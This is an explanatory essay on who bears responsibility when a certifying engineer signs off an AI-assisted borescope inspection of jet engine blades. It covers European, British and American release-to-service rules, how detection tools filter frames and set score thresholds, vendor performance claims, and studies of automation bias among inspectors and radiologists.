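# Who is responsible when an engineer signs off an AI-assisted inspection in safety-critical maintenance

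## Who signs for an inspection and what the signature means

Under European and American rules, an airliner may not return to service after an inspection, repair or other maintenance until an authorised person has signed a statement about the work. In Europe this statement is the certificate of release to service, or release for short. The regulations call the people who may sign it "certifying staff"; a plainer term is certifying engineers. The engineer signs on behalf of a maintenance organisation, the approved company that does the work.

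Much of maintenance consists of looking for defects. An inspector may slide a borescope, a camera on a thin probe, into an engine to see the blades without taking the engine apart. Other inspectors use ultrasound or X-rays to search inside a metal part, which is a form of non-destructive testing. AI tools now do some of this work by marking possible defects in an image, measuring them or ranking them for a person to review. The company that develops such a tool and puts it on the market is its producer. A person still signs the release, so when a tool misses a defect and the aircraft flies, that person has signed for an inspection that a machine partly performed. What they promised depends on what the signature meant when people did the whole inspection.

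### The missed-crack case

In this invented example, an airline hands over an aircraft for a scheduled borescope inspection of one stage of 80 turbine blades, with the engine still on the wing. An inspector feeds the probe through an access port, turns the rotor so that each blade passes the camera, and saves the video. An AI tool reviews the video and reports no blade outside limits. The inspector enters that result on the work card and signs for the task. A certifying engineer signs the release. Some weeks later, a blade breaks in flight at a crack that was already there when it was inspected.

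Nobody in this story recorded a finding, which is a statement that a possible defect is present, with its location and size. So nobody made a disposition, which is the decision to accept, monitor, repair or reject the part. It is unknown whether a careful person watching the same video would have seen the crack, and that question should stay open because much of the argument about blame depends on it.

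### From work order to release

By the time an engineer inspects an engine, the manufacturer has usually decided which blades must be examined, how often, and how long a crack may be. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), the basic European text on keeping aircraft airworthy, requires every aircraft to have a maintenance programme that complies with the instructions the makers of the aircraft and engine issue as holders of the design approval. An operator can use its own data to argue for longer intervals, but the authority must directly approve the change if the task is safety-related.

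The airline and the maintenance organisation then agree a work order. Under an amendment to Part-145, the annex on maintenance organisations, the order must make clear what maintenance the customer wants (European Commission, 2021). The organisation copies the manual's instructions onto a work card, or refers to them precisely, and divides long or complex tasks into stages.

An inspector examines the part. The United Kingdom kept the European Union's rules when it left and now amends its own copy. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) classes borescoping as non-destructive inspection rather than testing, so the approval ratings for testing don't cover it. Under the CAA's *AMC 145.A.30(f) Personnel requirements*, the organisation should still train and assess the people who "carry out and interpret such inspections". The FAA's *AC 65 31B*, an advisory circular from the American regulator, also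 treats performing a test and interpreting its result as two skills that both need trained people. In the missed-crack case, the tool does most of the interpreting but doesn't carry out the inspection.

The inspector signs off the task after finishing it. In a policy paper on maintenance roles, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2023) describes a sign-off as a statement that one task or group of tasks "has been correctly performed". A sign-off is a smaller act than the release because it relates to a single step of the process.

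If the inspector had recorded a crack, the matter would have gone to someone with more authority. Under point M.A.403(b) of the European Commission's rules, only certifying staff or another properly authorised person can decide, using the maintenance data, whether a defect seriously endangers flight, what must be fixed before the next flight and what can wait. The exception is when the pilot or certifying staff use the approved list of equipment that may be out of order. If the work turns up a new defect, the maintenance organisation must also ask whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness to agree to the repair.

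This reservation protects human judgement only over defects that somebody has found. If a tool reports three doubtful blades, the engineer decides what to do about each one. But if the tool misses a defect and reports nothing, the engineer never gets to exercise that judgement, because the decision that matters was made earlier, during the search for defects.

### What the European certificate states

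The European Commission's point 145.A.50(a) permits the release only when certifying staff have verified that the organisation properly carried out all the maintenance the customer ordered and followed its own approved procedures. The engineer also takes into account whether the right maintenance data were available and in use. There must be "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety".

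The CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance* gives the standard wording for the certificate (an AMC, or "acceptable means of compliance", is official guidance on how to satisfy a rule). The certificate states that "the work specified, except as otherwise specified, was carried out in accordance with Part ..." and that, in respect of that work, the aircraft or component "is considered ready for release to service". It also includes the organisation's approval number and the signer's identity. An abbreviated certificate may replace the whole statement with "Part-145 release to service".

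This promise covers only the work that the customer and the organisation agreed in the work order or contract, as the CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* explains. It does not mean that the whole aircraft is safe. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-145* (2023) relates the certificate to the task in the design holder's or operator's instructions, or in the maintenance programme. The certificate therefore does not cover a crack in a stage of blades that nobody was asked to inspect.

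The promise also covers only known dangers. The CAA says that flight safety is endangered by significant cracking of primary structure and by any instance where nobody could assure safe operation. A cracked turbine blade would surely qualify if anyone knew about it. Nobody knew about the crack in the missed-crack case, so that clause of the certificate was true.

The remaining condition, "properly carried out", is harder to judge. The ordered work was an inspection, and a proper inspection can still miss a crack, even when done by a person with good eyesight and good light. But if the manual requires a trained person to view every blade and no trained person did, the release was false when it was signed, whether or not a blade was cracked. If the organisation's approved procedures let the tool do the viewing and everyone followed them, the release was arguably true, even though the blade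 broke.

Having the tool do the viewing instead of a person looks like a modification of the maintenance instruction, at least where the instruction is clearly written for a person. The European Commission lets an organisation modify an instruction only under a procedure in its exposition, the manual that describes how the organisation works. The organisation has to demonstrate that the change gives an equal or better standard of maintenance and inform the author of the instruction, which for a turbine blade would normally be the engine manufacturer.

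Point 145.A.48 also makes the organisation responsible for all maintenance within its approval. The organisation must ensure that a general check is done to confirm that no tools or stray parts remain in the aircraft and that the access panels are back on. It must minimise the risk of errors, and of repeating an error in identical tasks, and must apply an error-capturing method after any critical maintenance task.

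That last duty may not require a second look at the blades. The European Commission defines a critical maintenance task as one that involves assembling or disturbing a part where a mistake could directly endanger flight. Opening and refitting an engine's access port might meet that definition, but looking at a blade disturbs nothing. The compulsory double check could therefore cover the plug in the port but not the reading of the video.

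The European text requires the certifying staff to have verified the work themselves. The CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), the British text, requires only that "it has been verified", without specifying by whom. The difference is smaller in practice, since European engineers also depend heavily on checks that other people have made.

### The American rules

American law sets out the same commitment across several texts. Section 43.9 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the general rule on maintenance records, though certain periodic inspections have their own entry. A Section 43.9 entry describes the work, gives the completion date, and names whoever did the work if someone else approves it. It also includes the approver's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. The signature approves the return to service only for the work performed.

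Section 121.709 requires airlines operating under Part 121 to prepare an airworthiness release or a log entry. The signer certifies that the work met the requirements of the airline's manual, and that an authorised person inspected every item that required inspection and found the work satisfactory. The signer also certifies that, so far as this work is concerned, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation, and that no known condition makes it unairworthy. That last statement is again limited to "known" conditions.

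The phrase about items that required inspection has a technical sense, which comes from Subpart L of Part 121, the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* (1964), much amended since (the eCFR is the government's online edition of the regulations). An airline's manual must list the items where bad work or wrong parts could endanger the aircraft. For each of them a second person inspects what the first has done, under these conditions:

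- Nobody may perform the required inspection of their own work.
- Inspectors need a certificate, training and an authorisation, and the airline or its contractor keeps a list of them by name, job title and permitted inspections.
- The inspection function stays organisationally separate from the rest of maintenance, up to the level of the manager in charge of both.
- Only the inspection unit's own supervisors, or a manager at that higher level, may overrule an inspector's decision.

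The overruling rule shows that American regulators worried about a production manager with a late aircraft putting pressure on an inspector who rejects the work. The rules for smaller commercial operators are much the same. The eCFR's *Required inspection personnel* includes an exception for helicopters at remote sites, where a trained pilot may do the inspection if no other qualified person is available. A mechanic other than the one who did the work must still inspect it eventually, and the item must be inspected after every flight until then.

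A required inspection is a second look at somebody's work, so a scheduled borescope inspection doesn't automatically get one. An airline could designate it as an item that needs one, but if both people relied on the same tool's report, the second look would not really be separate from the first.

### What the engineer may take on trust

A certifying engineer must verify the work before signing. No engineer repeats all of it, and no regulator expects that. For heavy maintenance of large aircraft, EASA describes three layers. An authorised person does the task and signs it off. Support staff, who are licensed engineers, verify the work as it proceeds. A certifying engineer with a category C licence follows the whole event, visits the hangar regularly, checks that all the ordered work is complete or properly deferred, and signs the release. In lighter work, including the missed-crack case, there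 are often only two layers, the person who does the task and a category B engineer who verifies and releases it. EASA expects the signer to be more closely involved in such work. Engineers with the most limited authorisations may sign only for work they did themselves.

Verification has three parts. The engineer monitors progress and asks about difficulties, assists by questioning and helping the staff, and checks the records, the general condition of the aircraft and the completed tasks. Verification can be lighter when skilled people do a familiar job with clear instructions, but complex or critical work, fatigue and difficult surroundings call for more. EASA prints a warning about complacency next to the lightest level. The level "cannot be zero", paperwork alone is not enough, and nobody may verify from a remote location. The engineer always makes the final decision on whether to check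 more.

So the engineer personally vouches for having verified the work to a sufficient level and for knowing of nothing dangerous, but not for having seen each blade. The inspector is responsible for seeing each blade and, as the authorised person, assumes "the full responsibility for the completion of the task" under the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*. If there is also an independent inspection, a second qualified person attests that the task is satisfactory and that they found no deficiencies.

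Engineers rely most heavily on colleagues' sign-offs when the work is specialised. EASA treats people who carry out specialised tasks as authorised persons within their own field, so an engineer who can't read an ultrasonic trace can accept the sign-off of a colleague who can. This looks like the nearest human parallel to relying on an AI tool, because the engineer accepts a result they could not have produced. But the organisation has assessed the specialist's competence, the specialist has signed for the step under their own name, and the engineer can ask how sure they are about an odd echo near the bolt hole.

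Abbas and Khare (2024), in *Potential errors during final inspection and certification process of an aircraft component*, reviewed the procedures of three maintenance organisations, interviewed ten experts and put the results to a group of 14 certifying staff. They identified 39 potential errors in final inspection and certification, of which 48.7% were checking errors. That percentage is a share of the kinds of error experts thought possible, not a measure of how often engineers fail to check. It does suggest that people in the trade regard checking as the weak point of the final signature, even when no AI is involved.

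A tool fits badly into this scheme because the factors that justify a lighter check are mostly facts about people and their instructions. EASA's *Annex II (Part-145)* also defines an error as "an action or inaction by a person", so a tool's miss is not strictly an error, though a person's acceptance of it might be. The tool holds no authorisation and signs nothing, so in the missed-crack case the inspector's sign-off covers both the tool's reading of the video and the inspector's own handling of the probe. An engineer who trusts the inspector is therefore also trusting the tool, perhaps without realising it.

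Engineers have always relied on tools that cannot sign for an inspection. The CAA's *An Introduction to Aircraft Maintenance Engineering Human Factors for JAR 66* (2002), a text for trainee engineers, recommends good tools, along with training and duplicate inspections, as ways to work around human unreliability. Regulators do not license instruments such as torque wrenches, but they control them in other ways. Under the eCFR, for example, the airline's manual must provide for periodic calibration of precision tools and test equipment used in required inspections.

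I don't think the reply quite works for the tool in the missed-crack case. A torque wrench gives a number, which a person compares with the limit. This tool makes the comparison itself and reports a conclusion, "none outside limits", as a colleague would. It does a specialist's job but is documented as an instrument. Anyone defending the engineer's reliance on it needs a substitute for the specialist's assessed competence and for the conversation about the odd echo.

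### Who else has a duty

The release carries one engineer's name, but several other parties have duties that bear on the same blade.

The maintenance organisation must have an accountable manager with the corporate authority to ensure that the company can finance and carry out its maintenance according to the rules. This manager must provide the necessary resources and sign a statement that the organisation will always work in accordance with Part-145. If someone else is chief executive, that person countersigns the statement. The European Commission also requires a staffing plan with enough qualified people to do the work and inspect it. If the organisation bought the tool to halve the time for a borescope inspection and left the engineer ten minutes for verification, that was a decision at the accountable manager's level.

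The airline, as the operator, is responsible for the continuing airworthiness of the aircraft it flies. Under the European Commission's rules, a licensed airline meets this responsibility through a continuing-airworthiness management organisation, which is normally part of the airline or its group. That organisation manages the maintenance programme and gives or withholds agreement when the hangar reports a new defect. Under the American rules in the eCFR, the airline is "primarily responsible" for airworthiness, even when it contracts the work out.

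The engine manufacturer supplies the instructions and limits that everyone else follows. It should also learn when they fail, because a maintenance organisation has to report a dangerous condition to the design approval holder as well as to its authority. If the manual allowed too long an interval between inspections for this type of crack, even a flawless reading of the video might only have postponed the failure.

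The company that makes the tool is not on this list. It may also be the engine manufacturer, or an approved organisation in some other capacity, but the maintenance rules described here give a company no duty simply because its software analysed the video.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

After the blade breaks, people will ask who was responsible, and they may be asking about role, accountability, cause, moral blame or liability. The signature is almost enough to establish role and accountability, but the other three depend on further facts.

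Something is causally responsible for an event if it helped bring the event about. The crack caused the blade to break, and the tool's report helped keep the blade in the engine. A crack or a piece of software can be responsible in this sense, which does not imply fault.

Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job and exists before anything goes wrong. The certifying engineer had to verify the inspection whether or not any blade had a crack. The European Commission uses this sense when it makes any person or organisation performing maintenance "responsible for the tasks performed".

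Whether someone deserves moral blame depends on what they knew and what they could have done. An engineer who signed without asking any questions because the shift was ending seems to deserve some blame. An engineer who checked a sample of the video, found it clear and had no reason to doubt the rest seems to deserve much less, even though the same blade broke in both cases.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask. When their oversight work requires it, inspectors from a European aviation authority may demand an on-the-spot oral explanation from any of a maintenance organisation's personnel. The engineer in the missed-crack case would have to tell them why the release seemed justified, and would need to say more than "the tool found nothing".

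Liability is legal exposure to compensation, punishment or the loss of a licence. The airline might claim the price of a ruined engine from the maintenance organisation. It could do so even when nobody there had behaved badly, if their contract put that loss on the organisation.

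## What an AI inspection tool does before the engineer signs

In the missed-crack case, the tool's result is one line on the work card, "no blade outside limits". To produce it, the software had to extract usable images from a video, search them for damage, discard the weaker detections, and classify and measure any that remained. People, often at another company, set the rules for nearly all of these steps in advance. The certifying engineer normally sees only the result, and the inspector who held the probe may not see much more.

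Not every tool includes every step. Producers mostly describe their products in announcements and brochures, so much of the detail below comes from research systems.

### From the camera to usable frames

Image capture determines which surfaces anyone can examine later. In an ordinary borescope inspection, the inspector chooses the angle, the light and the speed at which the rotor turns. Bjerregaard's *New AI-Guided Engine Borescope Inspection Tool* quotes Dean Rheaume, a sales director at the borescope maker Waygate Technologies, who says that inspectors struggle to capture consistent images and so miss damage or report things they shouldn't. To address this, Waygate sells an on-screen template that shows how each blade should sit in the picture. The template's designer then largely decides what counts as a proper view.

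If no frame shows the root of a blade, no later step can find a crack there. An engineer would notice the missing view only by comparing the saved pictures with a list of the required views.

The software also has to keep track of which blade is which. *Automatic Borescope Damage Assessments for Gas Turbine Blades via Deep Learning* (Wong, Seshadri and Parks, 2021) describes a program that compares each frame with the few before it. The program gives a blade the same number as the nearest blade in the earlier frame, provided the distance between them is below a limit that the user sets. This works if blades barely move from one frame to the next. If the inspector moves the camera too quickly or the video has a break in it, the program can give a blade the wrong number, and a finding may be attached to the wrong blade.

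Wong and colleagues' program then discards any frame in which the blade takes up less than a user-set area, because damage is unlikely to show clearly in a small view. But they also point out that the same damage can appear in some frames and disappear in others as the light and angle change, so a filter could remove the only frames in which a crack was visible.

A well-designed tool would record that it had no good view of a blade. Roboflow, a vendor, promises in *Automated Borescope Inspection AI* that low-confidence frames go to a person and that degraded footage leads to a repeat inspection. If a tool drops frames without recording it, a blade with no usable pictures produces no alert, just like an undamaged blade.

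### Detection and the score threshold

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs that learn to recognise damage from examples that people have labelled. The labels largely determine what the network can find. Wong and colleagues had 4,881 frames from two public videos of compressor blades and labelled 104 of them, 89 for training and 15 for testing, which was enough for a demonstration. Commercial training sets are larger. Baker Hughes' *The Evolution of Powerful Video Borescopes* reports over 8,000 images for one model from Waygate, which Baker Hughes owns. But if the people labelling a training set overlook hairline cracks, the network learns to treat such cracks as ordinary metal, and an engineer in the hangar doesn't see the labels.

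A network can also learn the wrong cue. Borescope recordings often carry text and icons on the screen. For *Robust AI-Assisted HPC Borescope Inspection*, a conference poster on high-pressure compressor blades, Tse (2026) trained a network on these overlays alone. It still separated defective stages from clean ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on defective and clean items) of up to 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. When Tse blacked out the overlays, the figure fell to 0.5. A producer who skipped this check could publish an excellent test result for a tool that relied partly on the overlays.

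The network gives each suspected defect a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the tool shows only those that score above a threshold. If the crack in the missed-crack case had scored 0.42 and the threshold was 0.50, the tool would have reported nothing on that blade. A threshold of 0.40 would have shown the crack, probably along with more patches of soot and glare on other blades. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many missed defects to risk in exchange for fewer false alarms.

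The producer may fix this threshold or let the maintenance organisation adjust it. Both have reason to avoid false alarms, which can lead to a sound engine being taken off the wing. Baker Hughes' *More Visual Inspection Features on MViQ+ Borescope* lists among the benefits of the Rolls-Royce borescope "avoiding unnecessary conservative decisions" to remove an engine or replace a part. That aim is legitimate, but a threshold chosen to serve it could also hide faint cracks, and the engineer would not see the threshold or the suspected defects that scored below it.

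Some tools apply a further test across several frames. *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope* (Alhart, 2024) attributes part of the companies' reduction in false alarms to "temporal smoothing", which they use to confirm detections. This smoothing usually gives more weight to a possible defect that persists from frame to frame. That helps the tool discount intermittent glare, but it may also discount a crack that catches the light only briefly.

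### Naming, measuring and applying the limits

When the detector finds damage, the tool or the inspector must classify it, because the manual's limits depend on the type of damage and its location. For *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021), Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues spent 43 hours observing, interviewing and testing 11 inspectors of engine parts. They found that a nick and a dent of the same width and depth can get different verdicts, and that a defect permitted in one zone of a part may be unacceptable in another. The inspectors often told nicks from dents by running a stylus over the damage to feel for the raised metal typical of a nick.

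The broad categories that suit a neural network may not suit the maintenance manual. Wong and colleagues put nicks, tears and cracks into one class, "material separation", so someone would still have to identify which it was before looking up the limit. An engineer can catch a wrong label if the report includes the picture, because the tool has at least flagged something to look at.

Measuring a defect also requires choosing where it ends. Waygate's borescopes can project patterns of light onto a surface and calculate its three-dimensional shape, and Baker Hughes describes inspectors placing cursors on the result to size a defect. If the inspector places the cursor short of a crack's faint tip, the recorded length is too short. With automatic measurement, the software sets the endpoints instead. In either case, the report may give a single length without noting that the tip was hard to see.

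The limits come from the manufacturer. The syllabus for Rolls-Royce's *Trent XWB Borescope Inspection* (2025), a course for people who assess damage, refers them to the aircraft or engine maintenance manuals. Software that automatically compares damage with those limits needs its own copy of the current revision for the right engine. With an outdated copy, it could pass a crack that exceeds the manual's current limits, and repeat the error on every engine until somebody noticed. An engineer can check the revision number only if the report includes it.

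Finally, the software writes the report. GE Aerospace's *Blade Inspection Toolkit* describes an automatically generated document that contains the blades the operator flagged, the operator's notes and any measurements. Customers can export all the inspection data or only an overview of the highlighted blades. A busy engineer will prefer the overview, which leaves out any blade whose defect was missed.

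### Four designs, by what reaches a person

A tool that only guides image capture leaves the search for damage to people. It shows where to put the probe and may save a picture of each blade, and the inspector then looks at them all. The tool's errors are mostly bad or missing views.

Other tools, such as Waygate's live defect detection, draw a box around each suspected defect in the image. The inspector still sees the whole image, so they can look for cracks the tool hasn't marked.

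An AI inspection tool may rank images with the most suspicious first, or select some for review. The order matters because an inspector with an aircraft waiting may never reach an image of a cracked blade ranked 70th out of 80, even though it is in the file.

With automatic clearance, the tool passes some items and nobody reviews them. This is in effect what happened in the missed-crack case, where the inspector copied the tool's result onto the work card without watching the video. The producer might have intended the software as a second check, but the maintenance organisation's procedure or habits can turn a marked-up video into automatic clearance without anyone changing the software.

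Tse's proposed system for compressor inspections is designed to clear stages automatically. It marks each stage (a whole row of blades) as pass, needs review or flag. According to the abstract of *Robust AI-Assisted HPC Borescope Inspection*, it also supplies the timestamped frames that support each decision, so that an auditor can trace it. This is better than a verdict alone, because an engineer who doubted a pass could look at those frames first.

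Tse tested the system on 48 stages from six engines, using models trained without data from the engine being tested. It caught 86.7% of the defective stages and passed 77.8% of the clean ones. It passed 37.5% of all stages automatically, which Tse counts as a reduction in workload. The rates match a split of 30 defective and 18 clean stages, which would mean that 4 of the 18 stages passed automatically had a defect. Because there were so few stages, Tse's interval for the share of defective stages caught is wide, from about 70% to 95%.

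The system looks for dents and nicks, so these figures don't directly measure how well it would detect cracks or inspect turbine blades. The successful version averages over a stage's frames, which also matters for a rare defect. Tse's test had about 3,000 frames per stage, so a damaged blade that appeared in 30 of them would account for about 1% of the average. Tse also tried methods that relied on counts or scores alone, but they flagged nearly every stage and saved no work.

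Camera position was a more serious problem. When Tse trained the network on views of the blades from the leading edge to the tip and tested it on views of the root and platform, balanced accuracy averaged 0.501, about the same as guessing. The transfer failed on four of the seven engines. A maintenance organisation that bought such a tool and then changed its camera angle could lose most of the tool's protection, and the reports would look the same as before.

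### The tools in use in 2025 and 2026

GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool photographs turbine blades while the engine is on the wing. GE Aerospace (2025) announced in February that more than a dozen of its own facilities and customers were receiving a version for the LEAP engine, which powers many single-aisle airliners. Airlines and workshops had by then used the tool on the larger GEnx engine for about three years. The AI guides technicians on which images to review and, according to GE Aerospace slides, does so through "machine vision-based defect recognition". The tool therefore selects or ranks images, but GE Aerospace doesn't say in the announcement whether a technician must still look at every blade. Technicians make the final decision on whether a blade is serviceable, according to *Safe at Home and in the Air*, a GE Aerospace article (Stowe, 2025).

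GE Aerospace says the tool cuts inspection time for GEnx turbine blades from 3 hours to 1.5. The company also claims better accuracy than a standard borescope inspection, but its announcement gives no rate of missed defects or false alarms.

Waygate's software marks possible defects on live video from compressors. The October 2024 update, which the company developed with GE Aerospace, raised recall by 33.6% and precision by 13.5% over the previous version, according to Alhart. Recall is the share of real defects that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. These figures come from the companies themselves and are relative increases. The announcement doesn't give the starting values, so recall could have risen from about 30% to 40% or from about 60% to 80%.

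In April 2026 the two companies added templates for the GEnx turbine blades. GE Aerospace (2026) describes image overlays that match the tasks in the maintenance manual, automatic picture labelling, and automated and manual 3D measurement. The overlays are a form of guided capture and address the inconsistent views that Rheaume described.

Rolls-Royce's Intelligent Borescope Method automates more of the image capture. According to a Baker Hughes case study, a motor turns the engine until a blade is in position, the borescope takes the picture, and an app on the handset analyses it. In *Great data makes AI useful*, a Rolls-Royce page, Hresko says the company uses AI in apps that "aid the sentencing of observations". Sentencing is the trade's word for disposition, the decision to accept or reject, so the AI is meant to assist with that decision as well as with the search. Hresko claims that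 the algorithms identify even the smallest wear accurately, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. In *Developing Rolls-Royce's Intelligent Borescope with AI*, published before the launch, Roke, one of the developers, claims a 75% reduction in time for certain inspections.

Cameras on drones do similar work on the outside of the aircraft. Donecle, a French company that combines drones with AI, raised €10 million in April 2026 to expand in Europe and the United States (McNabb, 2026, *Donecle Raises €10 Million to Expand Drone-Based Aircraft Inspection Platform*). Aviation Week reports that Delta Air Lines is allowed to inspect its Airbus and Boeing aircraft by drone, and that Boeing has added drones from Donecle and its competitor Mainblades to the 737 maintenance manual. Permission to take drone pictures doesn't by itself determine who or what may interpret them.

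The same product can have a different status from one country to another. Jet Aviation, a maintenance company, uses Donecle's technology in Switzerland for general visual inspections, with the authority's approval. In the United States, it launched the service in May 2026 only for non-regulated work, such as pre-sale inspections, according to Asian Aviation's *Jet Aviation launches drone/AI inspection tech* (2026). Systems with fixed cameras are less mature. *Automated Multi-Camera Inspection System for Aircraft* (Rice, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for inspecting the upper surface of an airframe, which was demonstrated on a large model aircraft.

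### An early comparison of people and software

None of these company figures compares a tool with an inspector on the same blades. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* (Aust and Pons, 2022) made that comparison with the technology of the time. The 50 participants, all from one engine workshop, were 18 inspectors, 16 engineers and 16 assembly operators. The blades came from the high-pressure compressor of the V2500 engine. Some were sound, and others had dents, bends, nicks, tears or damaged tips.

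| Task | Test items | Result for people | Result for technology | Time per blade (people / technology) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of loose blades | 118 images | 76.2% | Image processing: 48.8% | 15 s / 0.2 s |
| Borescope stills | 20 images | 63.8% | AI software: 47.4% | 21 s / 0.025 s |
| Blades in the hand | 26 blades | 84.0% | 3D scanner: 100% | 22 s / 55 s |

Most of the percentages measure accuracy, which counts correct verdicts on both sound and damaged blades. The paper is a little inconsistent about this, since it also describes the 63.8% as the share of defects that people detected.

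The image-processing program compared a blade's outline with that of an undamaged blade. Aust and Pons had written it to find edge damage, so it often missed dents on the flat of the blade. The borescope AI was a commercial prototype whose inner workings they could not examine. It missed every bend but raised false alarms half as often as people did. The 3D scanner found every deviation, but it can't be used in a borescope inspection because the blade must first be removed from the engine.

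The AI worked at a disadvantage because it had single stills, while a real inspection would give it 30 to 60 frames of each blade. People also lost the cues they get from movement. The borescope test used 20 images and one prototype, so its result is weak evidence even about 2022 and doesn't show how a tool sold in 2026 performs. Tse's test and Waygate's update are more recent, but Tse measured software alone and Waygate compared its model with its own predecessor.

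The findings on consistency are probably less outdated. Every technology gave the same result when it was used on the same blade twice, whereas people agreed with themselves 82.5% of the time and with each other only 15.4% of the time. Consistency is useful for tracking wear, but it also means that running the same software again on the same video is not a second inspection, because the software will miss any crack it missed the first time.

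Aust and Pons also scored each option on weighted criteria, including speed, consistency and documentation. The AI scored slightly higher than the human inspectors, with 327.6 points against 319.2, even though it had been less accurate on the same images. They present the scoring as a proof of concept and warn against generalising from it. Still, a manager using a reasonable-looking procurement method like this one could choose a tool that misses more than human inspectors do.

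Researchers have suggested two ways to combine people and software in future work. The tool could scan first and the person could then confirm what it marks, or both could inspect every blade independently, with an expert called in when their results differ. Independent inspection takes more time, but it gives the person a chance to find a crack the tool has missed.

### Decisions made before the engineer looked

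In the missed-crack case, "no blade outside limits" could mean that no usable frame showed the crack, that the crack scored below the threshold, or that the tool found it and measured it as acceptable. The engineer who signed couldn't tell these apart from the work card. By then, other people had already made the following decisions, some of them by default:

- The engine manufacturer had decided how often to inspect the blades and how long a crack could be.
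- The producer had decided which kinds of damage to include in the training images, and whose labels to trust.
- The producer, or whoever configured the tool, had set the rule for discarding poor frames and the score below which a suspicion disappeared.
- Someone had decided whether a suspicion had to persist across several frames before it counted.
- Someone had loaded a set of damage limits into the software and was responsible for keeping it current, or nobody was.
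- The maintenance organisation had bought the tool, accepted the producer's evidence that it worked, and allowed a clear result to stand without anyone watching the video.
- The inspector had chosen the probe's angle and the speed of the rotor, and had then copied the tool's result onto the work card.

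## How often people catch the tool's mistakes

If the tool misses a cracked blade and reports "no blade outside limits", the blade stays in the engine unless a person finds the crack. In the experiment closest to this situation, a simulated nuclear inspection, trainee inspectors caught fewer than half of the defects that a program had supposedly missed. The other evidence below comes from nuclear plants, medicine, hiring and flight simulators. None of the evidence measures how well certifying engineers check a borescope tool, so the rates only suggest what could happen in a hangar.

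### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. With complacency, a closely related problem, people who supervise an automatic system often watch it less carefully than they would do the work themselves, so they notice its failures late or not at all. Neither is deliberate, unlike an engineer's decision to agree with the tool to stay out of trouble.

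Psychologists distinguish two errors that can follow. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false that the machine reported, as when the tool marks a streak of soot as a crack and the engineer agrees. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine did not report it, as in the missed-crack case.

If the engineer accepts a false alarm, the workshop will usually discover that the blade is sound. But if the tool and the engineer both miss a crack, nobody will know until the blade breaks or a later inspection finds it.

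The two errors also take different amounts of work to avoid. An engineer can reject a false alarm by looking at one marked spot, but has to search all 80 blades to find a missed crack. That search takes about as long as an inspection without the tool, and the organisation may have bought the tool to save that time.

People can also reject correct output, which researchers call disuse. An engineer who has seen twenty boxes around soot may dismiss the next one, even if it surrounds a crack.

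### Trainees checking a defect-finding program

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, describes an experiment in which 70 trainee inspectors checked reports of defects that a program had supposedly found. They received the reports with seven images of welds in copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 36 defect signals. The experimenter had prepared the reports and put seven mistakes in them: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

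The 68 trainees in the final analysis each accepted at least one mistake. On average, they accepted 1.75 of the three misses and 1.07 of the two false alarms, so they caught about 42% of the missed defects and 47% of the false alarms. These rates are surprisingly close, since catching a missed defect takes much more searching than catching a false alarm. A willing trainee may have been able to search all seven images completely, which is less likely with a long borescope video.

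The trainees' corrections raised the share of defects listed from 91% to 94%. But the share of correct sizes fell from 94% to 86%, because about 71% of the trainees got at least one size wrong where the report had it right. Bertović suspects that some of them misapplied the sizing rule or mishandled the spreadsheet, so the fall may have little to do with distrust of the program.

In screen recordings of 44 trainees, those who accepted two or three of the misses had zoomed in on fewer signals than those who accepted one or none. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people who relied on the report checked the signals less.

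Nobody in the experiment did the task without the program's report, which is a serious gap. Some of the missed defects may have been hard to see, so the trainees might have overlooked them anyway. Bertović left out this control group because earlier experiments had already shown the effect. One was a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, with participants who were not pilots. Those who had an automated aid detected 59% of the events they should have noticed, compared with 97% for those without it. 65% of the participants followed a wrong instruction from the aid at least once, even when other information contradicted it.

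The mistakes in the canister experiment were also unusually frequent, affecting 18% of the task, and every trainee met the first one within the first two images. Trainees who noticed a mistake early accepted an average of 2.86 of the seven, compared with 4.12 for those who noticed one later. An engineer who has used a tool for months without seeing it miss anything has had no such warning, so they could well catch fewer than 42% of its misses.

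### Mammography, with experienced readers

Checking mammograms for cancer is similar to inspecting parts for cracks, and researchers have tested radiologists with and without computer help. In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, summarised by Bertović, experienced readers judged 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on eleven, and left nine unmarked. Readers who saw the software's marks found significantly fewer of the cancers it had mismarked or missed than readers who worked alone.

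In a later experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion, and they chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

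These figures are historical and don't describe a current product. They measure what happens after a wrong suggestion, but not how often a real tool makes one. They also concern advice that the reader can see, so they are better evidence about accepting a wrong label than about finding a crack the tool didn't mark.

Experience does not always help people catch mistakes either. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, also summarised by Bertović, the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice what the automation had failed to report.

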